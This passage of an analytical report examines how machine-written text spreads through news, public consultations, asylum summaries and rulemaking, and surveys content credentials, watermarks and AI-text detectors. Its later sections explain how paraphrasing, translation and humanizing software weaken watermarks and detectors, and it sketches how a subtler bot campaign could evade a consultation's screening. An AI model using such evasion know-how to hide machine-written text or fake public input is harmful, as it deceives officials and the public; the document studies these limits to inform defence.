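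A statement's message includes how certain it is, who is making it and what it puts first. When models relay text, they tend to drop hedges and merge viewpoints, and a program that matches facts can still pass the result. Two careful officials could disagree about whether "residents broadly accept the change" fairly describes 4,000 replies, so no test can settle the question.

Readers could provide some of the missing scrutiny if they knew how a text had reached them, but they usually don't know. In a manual check of 200 newspaper articles that the detector had flagged, 94% of the publishers and 96.5% of the authors disclosed no AI use. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports that people's trust in an AI answer depends on the news brands it cites. A newspaper's name can therefore lend credibility to a sentence that none of its journalists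 wrote. Most readers won't compare that sentence with the article, since only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

### Corrections that do not reach the copies

As with the wrong count of objections, the ministry can correct its own page but not the copies, which here include the news articles, the forum post and the answers chatbots have already given. The resident who asked on Tuesday about the last bus won't hear about Wednesday's correction. A model trained on the first version keeps whatever it learned until its developer retrains it.

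Corrections reach a smaller share of copies the further those copies are from the source. Suppose, using invented rates, that each site watches only the page it copied, and that half of the sites pick up a correction when it appears there. Half of the direct copies then become correct, along with a quarter of the copies of those copies and an eighth of the next layer. A search tool that went straight to the original would avoid the problem.

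AI search tools haven't always cited the original source of a news story. In March 2025, researchers at the Tow Center gave eight of these tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. They chose excerpts whose original article appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools invented links and cited syndicated or copied versions of the articles. Licensing deals between publishers and AI companies didn't guarantee correct citations.

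The tools have improved since the Tow Center tested them. Citing a copy does no harm if the copy is accurate, but it can mislead readers if the publisher has corrected only the original. The Tow Center didn't test that case, so its results show how an outdated copy could reach a reader but not how often this happens.

### Whether public knowledge narrows over time

Several researchers worry about a slower effect, in which each answer may be accurate but the public gradually hears a narrower range of facts and views. Peterson (2024) simulated this in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*. The simulation represents all knowledge on a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and unusual ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people can each pay full price for a random sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample that comes only from the middle, or choose not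 to learn. Public knowledge is a curve fitted to the latest 100 samples. People observe which kind of sample has improved public knowledge more and adjust their choices.

Public knowledge ended up 0.09 from the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1, when AI was no cheaper, and 0.22 from it when AI was 20% cheaper. This gap depends on two assumptions. The first is that the AI leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average, which is almost half of a bell curve. When Peterson set the cut-off at two standard deviations instead, the effect was minimal. The second is that every ten rounds a new generation takes current public knowledge to be all there is. Without this assumption, the tails became thinner but the loss did not keep growing.

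A generation here can also mean one AI system working from another's output, which could shorten the process from decades to months. Peterson gives the hypothetical example of a person reading an AI summary of an AI-written article that drew on AI-edited Wikipedia pages. People in the simulation can protect themselves if they quickly notice that unusual knowledge is valuable and go back to paying for it.

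In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a 2026 working paper, Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar raise a similar worry for nearly the opposite reason. In their model, the danger is that AI advice is too good. MIT Stone Center's summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), gives the example of an engineer who tracks down a rare software bug and posts the solution on a public forum. If an AI agent fixes the bug instead, the engineer saves time but nobody writes the post. Once shared knowledge falls below a certain level, learning becomes less worthwhile, so people learn less and shared knowledge shrinks further.

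Moderately accurate AI is therefore preferable in the model. The proposed remedy is a temporary moratorium on AI agents, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that competitive markets would not accept such a cap in most cases, and that the result depends on how sharply people cut back their own learning, which is assumed rather than measured. It also questions the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge. That assumption is plainly false in mathematics after this year's AI-written proofs. It is more plausible for local affairs, where, for example, an AI system has no information that the last bus leaves before dialysis ends unless somebody reports it.

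*Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) describes a loop in which models suggest phrases, people and institutions adopt some of them, and later writers read and imitate the adopted phrases. For this to happen, somebody has to use a phrase and it has to last, for instance in a ministry's template for replies. Because many writers use the same few models, they can come to favour the same phrases without any coordination. Small changes can also add up. If machine phrasing replaced 5% of the remaining older phrasing each year, it would account for about 40% after ten years ($1 - 0.95^{10}$).

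Most of this loop runs through people, so it isn't strictly a recursive pipeline, although Liapis and Panagopoulos argue that people adopt most phrases out of routine, without much thought. They use the term "provenance laundering" for what happens when an official uses a model's phrase in a speech and listeners judge it as the official's own. Their paper is conceptual, and they acknowledge that the evidence so far mostly concerns single words. People can also resist, as when "delve" became much less common in scientific abstracts after it became known as a sign of ChatGPT.

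Measurements by Wright and colleagues support part of this worry. Every model they tested gave a narrower range of claims than search did, and larger models gave a narrower range than smaller ones. For five of eight countries, the models' answers to English questions matched English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language version. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds that a few widely used models could gain the agenda-setting power mass media once had, by influencing which issues people think about.

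Newer models have tended to give more varied answers, the opposite of what a collapse would produce. The public could still hear less variety if people move from search to chatbots faster than chatbots improve. About 10% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey used chatbots for news, up from 7% of online news consumers a year earlier. Letting models retrieve web pages also made their answers more varied, but Wright and colleagues warn that this benefit could disappear if machine-written text comes to dominate those pages.

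### Wider access to public language

The narrowing argument depends on comparing AI text with a wide choice of good human sources, which many people don't have. Liang and colleagues suggest that models help people who write in a second language, and that UN teams may use them to get updates out faster in a crisis. In complaints to the US consumer finance regulator in late 2024, they found somewhat higher AI use in areas with fewer university graduates (19.9% of complaint text, compared with 17.4%), which fits the idea that models help people who find official language difficult. But AI use was lower outside highly urban areas (10.9%, compared with 18.2%), so the benefit doesn't reach everyone equally.

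These figures show who uses the tools, not whether their complaints succeed. Liapis and Panagopoulos accept that a model can be "a technology of access", but point out that it gives people access by making them sound more alike. Someone with a strong complaint about a bank may consider that a minor drawback.

Translation and plain-language rewriting involve a similar trade-off. Without a machine translation, a resident who can't read the ministry's notice often has no notice they can use. A translation that loses some nuance can still be a large improvement if it gets essential details right, such as the time of the last bus.

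## Recursion in consultations, case summaries and rulemaking

A resident can ask a model to write a reply to a ministry's consultation notice. Officials may then use a second model to summarise the replies and a third to draft the rule. Governments and journalists have documented all three uses, but the evidence on machine-made submissions is more mixed than headlines suggest.

### The bots in a British vaping consultation

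In late 2023 the UK government asked the public about phasing out tobacco sales and restricting vapes. Its *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports 118,756 responses. Officials judged that automated programs had sent 90,835 of them (76%), discarded these and analysed the other 27,921.

Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore examined the discarded responses in a study published in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. Almost all of them opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Among genuine respondents, 79.6% supported restrictions and 18% opposed them. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), citing the paper, reports that 81.3% would have appeared opposed if the department had counted every response.

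A much smaller attack would have been enough. The percentages are consistent with about 26,800 genuine answers to the question, roughly 21,300 in favour and 4,800 against. On those figures, about 16,500 fake answers, less than a fifth of the number sent, would have wiped out the majority.

The Guardian called the senders "AI bots", and the Mirror's article, reprinted in Black (2026), *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, called them "AI robots". The paper itself doesn't identify the technology or the sender. According to Bot Mutiny, none of the flagged submissions contained free text, and all but two answered only three questions. They were often duplicates, arrived at high frequency from a small number of internet addresses, and didn't follow the path through the questionnaire that a person would have to take. A short script can do all of this, so generative AI probably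 played no part.

Maani and Gilmore could not check the department's classification because the department refused to release the technical data behind it. The classification is still believable, given how crude the submissions were, but the department's success against them is little evidence of how it would cope with a better attack. A model could write 16,500 different letters, and software could submit them slowly, from many addresses, through the normal form. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told the Guardian that every barrier against bots also makes it harder for real people to take part.

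### A consultation where models did write the replies

Generative AI played a part in the responses to the European Commission's 2026 call for evidence on tobacco law. The call drew more than 80,000 responses in a month, while 97% of similar exercises attract fewer than 1,000. The Dutch broadcaster NOS and the investigative programme Pointer analysed over 65,000 of the responses with the AI detector Pangram and other statistical models. They judged 35% of these very likely to be entirely AI-written, according to NL Times' *Most Dutch EU tobacco rule submissions were generated by a tobacco company’s* (2026). DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* puts the figure at about 30%.

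Many of the Dutch responses came from a tool that the tobacco company Philip Morris International advertised on posters in tobacco shops. Users answered questions about their smoking and chose from a list of "important aspects", and the tool wrote a first-person letter for them to submit. Eleven of the twelve aspects produced arguments against stricter rules. When the journalists tested the tool, its letters often included arguments they had not selected, such as the claim that stricter rules could backfire.

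The journalists linked 370 of the 786 Dutch responses they examined (47%) to the tool with high confidence, and only six of those 370 supported tighter regulation. The NL Times headline attributes most Dutch submissions to the tool, so it must rely on less certain matches. British American Tobacco used a similar tool, according to a motion in the Dutch parliament (Synhaeve, 2026, *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s*).

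Philip Morris replied that users could edit the text and decide what to include, as Torbidoni (2026) reports in *Philip Morris rejects press claims it 'rigged' the EU tobacco consultation*. This is a fair point about some users. If a smoker reads the draft, deletes an argument and sends the rest, the letter expresses that person's view, however the text was produced. But someone who just ticks boxes and presses "send" may never have read the arguments they put their name to. A detector can't tell these two people apart, because it analyses only the wording. According to DutchNews' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules*, the Dutch advertising watchdog reprimanded the company because the letters portrayed its products favourably, which broke the ban on tobacco advertising. The watchdog therefore didn't have to decide whether the letters expressed their senders' own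 views.

In *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), the National Committee Against Smoking, a French campaign group that strongly opposes the company, also distinguishes people who use AI to express their own opinion from people who send an industry's prepared arguments. An official who discards every AI-written letter would lose the first group's opinions too. Some people in that group may write poorly in an official language.

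Genuine responses can also be mistaken for automated ones, and accusations of bot activity are easy to make. During an earlier EU consultation on tobacco tax, a Politico newsletter suggested that bots had sent many of the responses, and one commentator wanted the Commission to disregard the results. Journalists at Clearing the Air, a website that favours vaping as a substitute for smoking, then analysed the responses with language models and found little repeated text and no suspicious bursts of submissions, according to an article in The Critic that was hostile to the tax. Clearing the Air and The Critic both have a side in the dispute, and a lack of repeated text is weak evidence against bot activity now that a model can word every letter differently.

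The Commission said it would take AI campaigns into account when weighing the responses. In *A story of two consultations*, an opinion piece on Clearing the Air, Beckett complains that the Commission's October summary covered only a separate questionnaire with about 41,700 responses and left out the 82,087 free-text responses. Beckett gives no evidence that the AI letters were the reason. If they were, the flagged letters led the Commission to leave out letters from tens of thousands of people whom no detector had flagged.

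Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, uses economic theory to predict this outcome. A detailed, well-written comment used to take time or lawyers' fees to produce, so it was a sign that the author had something at stake and something to say. Once a model can produce equally polished comments without either, officials can no longer tell informed comments from uninformed ones and may discount them all. Informed people then have less reason to write. George Akerlof described the same process in the used-car market, where buyers who can't recognise a good car won't pay what it is worth, so owners of good cars stop selling.

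Fake comments are much older than generative AI, though. In 2017, the US communications regulator received 22 million comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million were fabricated.

### The 500,000 comments on a US grant rule

In the summer of 2026, the White House budget office proposed rules that would give political appointees more control over federal grants. "Nearly a half-million public comments" had arrived, according to Chemnick (2026), *Trump grant rule sparks fears of politicized federal funding*. Regulations.gov showed 496,606 comments as received, but the agency had posted only 164,654. The half-million figure, the most widely reported comment count of the year, was wrong for a reason unrelated to AI.

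Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, explain how this could happen. When people attached a file to a comment, the form had a field for how many people it represented. They could enter any number up to 999,999, and the site added it to the total. Marcum and Haddad tried this on another proposal, and its count jumped from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Some of the gap on the grant rule may be real comments that the agency chose not to post, but Marcum and Haddad put the true count at just over 164,000.

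The agency that runs the site removed the question on 4 September but did not correct the old counts, so the page for the grant rule still shows 496,606. A chatbot that retrieves this official page has no basis for rejecting the number, and news articles from July will appear to confirm it. An aircraft maintenance order on the same site shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. A person who knows how little public interest such orders attract would see that the first figure is implausible, but a model compiling statistics on public participation might include it.

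### Why officials want a model to read the replies

Even the corrected number, 164,654 comments, is far more than a small team can read carefully. At two minutes each, reading them would take one person about 5,500 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, found that federal rulemakings attracted about 46,000 published comments a year from 2000 to 2007 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. Much of the growth came from a few proposals with very large campaigns, and most of it happened before people could use chatbots to write comments.

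Models can help by processing every comment in hours, applying the same instructions to each one, and translating comments that no one on the team could read. Without them, officials running a large consultation would skim many of the comments or leave them unread. Agencies also already condense comments by hand. The US environmental regulator, for example, posts one representative letter in place of thousands of identical ones.

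A model's consistency is a more doubtful advantage. Two tired officials may sort the same letter differently, but their mistakes partly cancel out. A model that misclassifies one letter about dialysis will probably misclassify the other ten in the same way.

The British vaping consultation used an older method for the genuine replies. Software grouped individuals' free-text answers by topic modelling, a statistical technique that finds words which tend to occur together. At least two officials then looked at each group of words and a sample of representative quotations, and gave the group a theme. Officials sorted the replies from 896 organisations by hand.

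In that procedure, people do interpret the responses, but only those the software selected. Eleven letters in 4,000 rarely form a statistical group, and "representative" quotations by definition express common views. A random sample would not help much, because if officials in the bus consultation read 50 replies chosen at random, they would have about a 13% chance of seeing at least one of the eleven.

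### How the Consult tool sorts replies

Consult, a tool built by the UK government's AI team, does a similar job with a language model. The model reads the replies in batches and proposes themes for each batch, then merges overlapping themes into a shorter list. Officials review and edit the list, and the model then assigns each reply to one or more themes from it.

The merging step is a hand-off, because the model works from its own earlier list of themes and not from the replies. If each batch held 50 replies, the dialysis patients' eleven letters would land in about ten batches. The model might describe them as "dialysis", "hospital appointments" or "getting to the clinic", and then merge all three into "access to services". An official who reviewed only the merged list would not know that the three themes had been separate. Consult has one large advantage over the ministry's invented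 pipeline: every reply keeps its label, so the official can open the theme "access to services" and read what people wrote.

In 2025 the Scottish Government was the first to use Consult on a live consultation, about rules for cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. More than 2,000 people and organisations had replied, and officials also reviewed every response themselves. The government's evaluation reported an F1 score of 0.76. This score combines precision (P), the share of the tool's labels that the officials agreed with, and recall (R), the share of the officials' labels that the tool had found:

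$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If precision and recall are equal, a score of 0.76 means that the officials considered about a quarter of the tool's labels wrong and that the tool missed about a quarter of theirs. Human coders also disagree with each other, so a score of 1 is unrealistic. The score would overstate the tool's accuracy if the officials saw its labels before choosing their own.

An overall F1 score also barely reflects how a tool handles rare points. Suppose the 4,000 bus replies have two labels each, for a total of 8,000. A tool that missed all eleven dialysis labels would lose 0.14 percentage points of recall. To find out whether a tool keeps such points, an evaluator has to choose some in advance and look for them, as with the rare groups in model training.

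Later in 2025 the government reported on a much larger job, more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking. That is about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts must have checked the themes and a selection of responses, and nobody read most of the rest.

### Standards for a machine summary

*Democracy's Compression Problem*, a 2026 essay by Beth Simone Noveck published by Reboot Democracy, supports such tools but sets conditions for their use. Noveck, who trains public servants in consulting the public, argues that governments already collect far more information than they can absorb. Residents' ideas are lost without a reply, and what front-line staff know stays inside their own office. AI makes it practical to listen, she says, but each summary determines what an institution learns.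 She proposes five standards, which are applied to the bus consultation in the table.

| Standard | What it would require of the ministry |
|---|---|
| Fidelity to what people said | The summary mentions dialysis and the last bus, not just "access" |
| Plurality and disagreement | A point that eleven people made appears alongside the common ones |
| Traceability | An official can get from the summary to the eleven letters |
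| Contestability | The patients can see how the summary represents them and object |
| Connection to decisions | The ministry explains what the letters changed, or why they changed nothing |

The essay doesn't test whether any tool meets the standards. The standards can also conflict with the purpose of a summary. If 4,000 replies contain 300 separate points, each made by only a handful of people, a summary that includes them all is too long for a minister. Traceability is the easiest standard to meet, since software only has to keep each reply's number attached to the sentence that draws on it. Contestability is the hardest, because most people who answer a consultation will never look at the summary.

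It matters more when the summary concerns one person.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has tested a language model that summarises asylum interview transcripts for the officials who decide the claims. In the ministry's own evaluation, published in 2025, the tool saved 23 minutes per case. The evaluators had removed 9% of the summaries from the trial because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. The Home Office says the tool only assists officials, who make every decision.

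Documents from the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, give a higher failure rate of 22%, or 45 of the 203 summaries checked. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 28%. The 22% figure isn't directly comparable with the 9%, because the two checks may have applied different tests and a failed summary doesn't necessarily contain an error that would change a decision.

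Small changes to a summary can matter a great deal in these cases, because officials often treat inconsistent dates as a sign that an account is untrue. An applicant may tell the interviewer "I think it was in March" and later give another date. If a model drops "I think" from the summary, as models often do when relaying a text, the summary records an uncertain memory as a firm statement, and the applicant then appears to contradict it.

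Applicants can obtain the record of their interview and submit corrections. The summary is an internal working document that they don't normally see, so they can't correct it, and even a perfect transcript doesn't help if the official relies on a faulty summary. An applicant may learn of a mistake in the summary only if the refusal letter repeats it. If the summary left out part of the account, the letter may not mention that part either, and the applicant can't tell whether the official considered it.

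The official could catch such errors by reading the transcript, but reading the whole transcript would use up much of the 23 minutes saved.

### Models that sort comments and draft rules

US agencies have gone further than British ones, at least in public. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), an excerpt from a Bloomberg report. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment.

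Other tools help write or repeal rules. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had built a tool to examine about 200,000 federal regulations and pick out those that no statute requires, with the aim of eliminating half of the total. The housing department had already used it on more than 1,000 sections of regulations, and an employee there said it had misread the law in several places.

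In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and have staff check the drafts. The department's top lawyer had told staff that rules needed only to be "good enough". An official at the department's transit agency predicted that people would eventually be left overseeing the interactions between AI systems. That would essentially be a recursive pipeline with human supervision.

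The stated safeguards consist mostly of this kind of review. Since April 2025, federal policy has also required testing, monitoring and human oversight for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It is arguable whether this covers a drafting tool, since a department could argue that the basis for the rule is the judgment of the official who signs it.

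### The duty to consider comments

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how US agencies make rules. An agency must publish its proposal, invite and consider public comments, and explain the final rule. Courts have read this as a duty to respond to significant comments, those that could, if correct, give the agency a reason to change the rule. Broughel explains that a court may strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored such a comment.

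The same duty applies to repeals. In the leading case, from 1983, the Supreme Court found that the road safety regulator had acted arbitrarily when it scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without properly considering a rule for airbags alone. British courts similarly require a public body to take the results of a consultation conscientiously into account before it decides.

The Act doesn't require agencies to weigh the volume of comments, as Marcum and Paine point out, so neither 496,606 nor 164,654 has much legal significance. An agency could be obliged to respond to a single letter showing that the last bus leaves before dialysis appointments end, while 10,000 copies of "keep our buses" might add very little.

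Tools that sort comments by sentiment therefore measure something that matters little under the law. For example, a commenter might write, "We support this rule, but rural clinics can't meet the April deadline because the only approved supplier delivers in June." A sentiment tool would correctly label this as support, but an official who read only the totals would miss the deadline problem, which needs an answer. Sentiment labels are useful for a press briefing or for deciding what to read first, but they can't replace a search for substantive points. A model might be good at that search too, and agencies could test it by checking whether it finds comments that lawyers have already marked as significant.

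### Why undisclosed use is hard to challenge

If a model drops a significant comment, the commenter can challenge the final rule without knowing that a model was involved. The comment is in the public file, the rule includes no response to it, and a court can compare the two.

A rule that does contain an answer is a harder case. Suppose the agency's model writes, "The Department considered concerns about access to medical appointments and concluded that existing services are adequate." This reads exactly as if officials had thought about the comment. If no official read the letter or weighed the point, the agency has not considered it in any meaningful sense, but readers cannot tell this from the text.

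Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, examines this problem in a 2026 article, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Anyone challenging a rule over improper AI use first has to know that the agency drafted it with AI. Agencies don't disclose this, and AI-generated text can pass unnoticed. Under the presumption of regularity, courts also assume that officials have done their jobs properly unless there is clear evidence to the contrary, and the agency holds the evidence a challenger would need.

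Dooling accepts that agencies can legitimately use AI to help write regulations, but holds that people should make the policy decisions. The public has never known which staff members wrote a regulation or whether an outside interest supplied the wording, and agencies have long paid contractors to help. That was tolerable while people could assume that the agency controlled the result.

Courts review the reasons an agency gives, and a sound reason is still sound when a model has written it. But the agency is also legally supposed to consider the comments before it decides, and a model can write a plausible justification for a decision already made on other grounds. Broughel thinks agencies justified decisions after the fact often enough before AI, and expects them to use better tools to produce better-looking justifications. Nick Caputo, whose essay Broughel was answering, replies that courts,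 Congress and the public can use AI too, and could check an agency's reasoning directly. Those checks would catch a missing response or a contradiction in the public file, but they wouldn't show whether an official had read anything.

Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules made with AI, according to SEJ. This gives agencies a reason to keep good records, but also a reason not to disclose what they used. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports similar concerns that AI could make decisions harder to explain and defend.

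The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, opened an inquiry on 26 October 2026 into how agencies process public comments. The inquiry could show which agencies rely on models and who checks the results. It may reveal less about who drafts the rules, because it focuses on how comments are handled. The Conference can only make recommendations.

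### Invented references in official reports

Government documents have already contained fabricated citations, a kind of AI error that outsiders can prove. In July 2025 the Australian employment department published a report on its automated system for penalising welfare recipients. It had paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 for the report. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte refunded part of the fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the team had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

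Other cases came to light in the same year. In May, the news site NOTUS found that the Trump administration's *Make America Healthy Again* report on children's health cited several studies that didn't exist. Officials blamed formatting problems. In Canada, a plan for Newfoundland and Labrador's schools contained at least 15 false citations, and the province's health workforce plan, for which Deloitte had charged nearly C$1.6 million, contained at least four. Deloitte said that it had used AI selectively for a small number of citations and stood by its recommendations.

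That defence may be sound in a narrow sense, because an author can reach a sensible recommendation and then ask a model to find support for it. But readers then can't check the recommendation, and the reference misleads them about how much research supports it.

A later model could easily spread an invented reference. Suppose the bus ministry's briefing cites a nonexistent study of rural transport and missed hospital appointments. A year later, another department's model retrieves the briefing and cites the study too, perhaps without mentioning the briefing. Someone who searches for the study then finds two government documents that seem to confirm each other, and the error would remain in the later document even if the ministry corrected its briefing.

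There is no documented case of a later text of this kind drawing on any of the four official reports. The risk is also easier to control than most in policy work, because software can look up every title in a library catalogue before publication. This check is fully external and takes almost no effort. It can't detect when a real study doesn't support the claim it is cited for. Someone has to read the study to find that out, and a model given the task could get it wrong.

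### Whether the three stages have joined up

There is no documented case of machines writing submissions, summarising them and drafting a rule from the summary without human interpretation in between. The British vaping consultation received automated submissions and used software to group the replies by theme. But officials discarded the automated submissions, which had no text to group anyway, and people reviewed the themes. In the EU case, models certainly wrote thousands of letters, but there is no public evidence that the Commission used a model to summarise them or to draft its proposals.

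The US Department of Transportation comes closest to having AI involved at every stage of a rule. It sorts comments with AI agents, has planned to draft rules with Gemini, and surely receives some AI-written comments by now. All three stages could occur in a single rule, but nobody outside the department can tell whether they have, because agencies don't disclose which rules they drafted with AI and the sorting tool's output doesn't appear in the public file. The lack of a documented case is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

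## Tracing machine-written text: labels, watermarks and records of origin

Outsiders could tell whether an agency's rule had passed through a chain of models if the text carried a record of how it was made. Developers use signed metadata, watermarks, detectors and internal logs to trace machine-written text. These tools differ in what they record, who can read it, and how much of it remains after another model has rewritten the text.

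### Signed metadata

Content credentials are signed records of a file's history. C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies, maintains the standard for them. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, each record, called a manifest, combines assertions about the file, a claim that gathers them, and a digital signature. One assertion might be that a generative model created the text.

The signature also covers a hash, a short code computed from the content. Changing even one letter of the content changes the hash, so a reader of the bus ministry's press release could confirm that the ministry signed it and that nobody has changed it since. The reader has to trust the ministry for everything else. If the ministry states that a person wrote the release, the signature proves only that the ministry said so.

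Plain text has no room for a manifest, unlike an image file. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes three ways to attach one. On a web page, the manifest or a link to it goes in the page's hidden header. In computer code, the manifest goes in a comment, and in plain text it follows the last word as a string of invisible characters. These characters are "variation selectors", which normally choose between versions of the character before them. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so software can write each byte of the manifest as one invisible character.

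Encypher, which wrote this part of the standard and sells related services, says these characters survive copying and pasting, but someone who copies only the second paragraph of the release leaves them behind. Encypher's validator reports an error when a document contains more than one manifest, so a chatbot's search tool that placed ten signed texts in one context would trigger that error if it kept the invisible characters. A tool that extracts only the visible text of a web page would lose the header too.

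In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a note for the committee that maintains Unicode, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that the scheme uses valid characters in a way the standard doesn't allow. Unicode has deprecated or abandoned several earlier attempts to put hidden information in text, partly because invisible characters can disrupt searching and display. Constable and Hadley accept that characters at the very end of a text are unlikely to cause those problems. The ministry could also store the manifest separately, in the kind of repository C2PA describes for formats such as text.

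When a model shortens the release, the new text has a different hash, so the old signature no longer applies. The software running the model could sign the new version and list the release as an ingredient, which the standard permits, but every program in the chain would have to do the same. Most text has never had a credential, so a missing one is not evidence of where the text came from.

### Watermarks

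A watermark is a pattern in the choice of words, so it needs no attached data. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the best-known method in 2023. Before the model picks each token, software uses the previous token and a secret key to split the vocabulary randomly into a "green" list and a "red" list, then makes green tokens somewhat more likely. Readers don't notice, because a sentence can usually continue in several good ways. Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens to check for the watermark.

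Suppose a text has T tokens, of which g are green, and the green list always contains a share γ of the vocabulary. A text without the watermark should have about γT green tokens. The test measures how far the count exceeds that, in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{g-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

With 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, an unmarked text would have about 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 7.1. A text with 130 green tokens has a z of 4.2. About one unmarked text in 90,000 would score that high by chance. If rewriting leaves only 108 green tokens, z falls to 1.1. About one unmarked text in eight would score that high, so the watermark is no longer detectable.

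A moderate rewrite can remove most of a watermark's signal. Whether a token is green depends on the token before it, so the signal survives only where both tokens remain next to each other. If a rewrite keeps a random half of the tokens, only about a quarter of the neighbouring pairs remain, and the surplus of 30 green tokens shrinks to about 8.

Watermarks are hard to detect in short texts, even when nobody has rewritten them. A 40-token text with the same proportion of green tokens has 26 green tokens, which gives a z of only 1.9. Predictable wording also weakens the signal. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) uses a typical setting that multiplies the odds of a green token by about 4.5. Where green and red tokens are equally likely, this raises the green share from 50% to 82%. But if a red token starts with a 99% probability,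 as the next word in the name of a law might, the model will still write it about 96% of the time. Official text is therefore harder to watermark than an essay, because it contains many names, dates and set phrases.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in 2024 and used in Gemini, draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them, with a secret key deciding each match. The detector checks whether the text contains more winning tokens than chance would produce. In *Vaporizer* (2026), automatic paraphrasing removed this watermark in at most 14% of attempts, and translation did so less often. Paraphrasing is a milder test than a pipeline that condenses 4,000 replies into one page, because a paraphrase keeps far more of the original wording than a summary does.

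*Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) tests watermarks after GPT-4o-mini has paraphrased the text or translated it into German or French. The paper also explains that the detector's threshold gives a 1% false-alarm rate on unmarked English text, but unmarked German text may score differently. A high detection rate after translation could therefore come with a false-alarm rate above 1%.

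Only someone with the key, or access to a service that holds it, can read a watermark. If the ministry bought its three models from three companies, it would need three detectors. The press release would carry at most the last model's watermark and no trace of the first two models.

### Detectors

Detectors classify text by its wording and work without the model developer's cooperation. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 unedited AI texts, which adds to the evidence that detectors do well on clear cases. With only 200 human texts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

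General-purpose models can now detect AI text too. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that they almost never mistook human documents for AI text, although they made this mistake more often with newer documents. One of them, Sol, cost $27 per 1,000 documents at list prices, compared with $376 for Pangram 4.1.

Edited text is harder to classify, partly because people disagree about what counts as AI-written. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before today's chatbots existed. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the originals, but after a model lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Whether those flags are false alarms depends on whether a lightly edited abstract still counts as human writing. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* compared the same two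 detectors on 1,000 articles and found that they disagreed on 118. In 108 of those, Pangram classified the article as AI-generated and GPTZero classified it as human.

A looser definition of AI text also means more false accusations. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false-alarm rates for a plain "AI" label on university application essays written before ChatGPT. GPTZero's rate was about ten times higher when "mixed" and lower-confidence results also counted as AI. In the bus consultation, a rise from, say, 0.1% to 1% would mean wrongly suspecting up to 40 residents instead of 4.

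Detectors have one advantage over watermarks in recursive pipelines. A second model that rewrites a text can destroy the watermark, but a detector may well flag the new text because it is still machine-written. But the detector can't show whether the text passed through one model or ten, or what material the first one drew on. Software designed to make text seem human can also defeat detectors. In the study of abstracts, fewer than 4% of AI rewrites were still detectable after such processing.

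### Screening a whole training set

A developer choosing training data can combine weak evidence from many documents. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, give a whole collection one score based on three measurements: how varied its vocabulary is, how quickly its rare word sequences thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable it is. They expect less disagreement on machine-written text. The score is the collection's distance from text written before generative AI:

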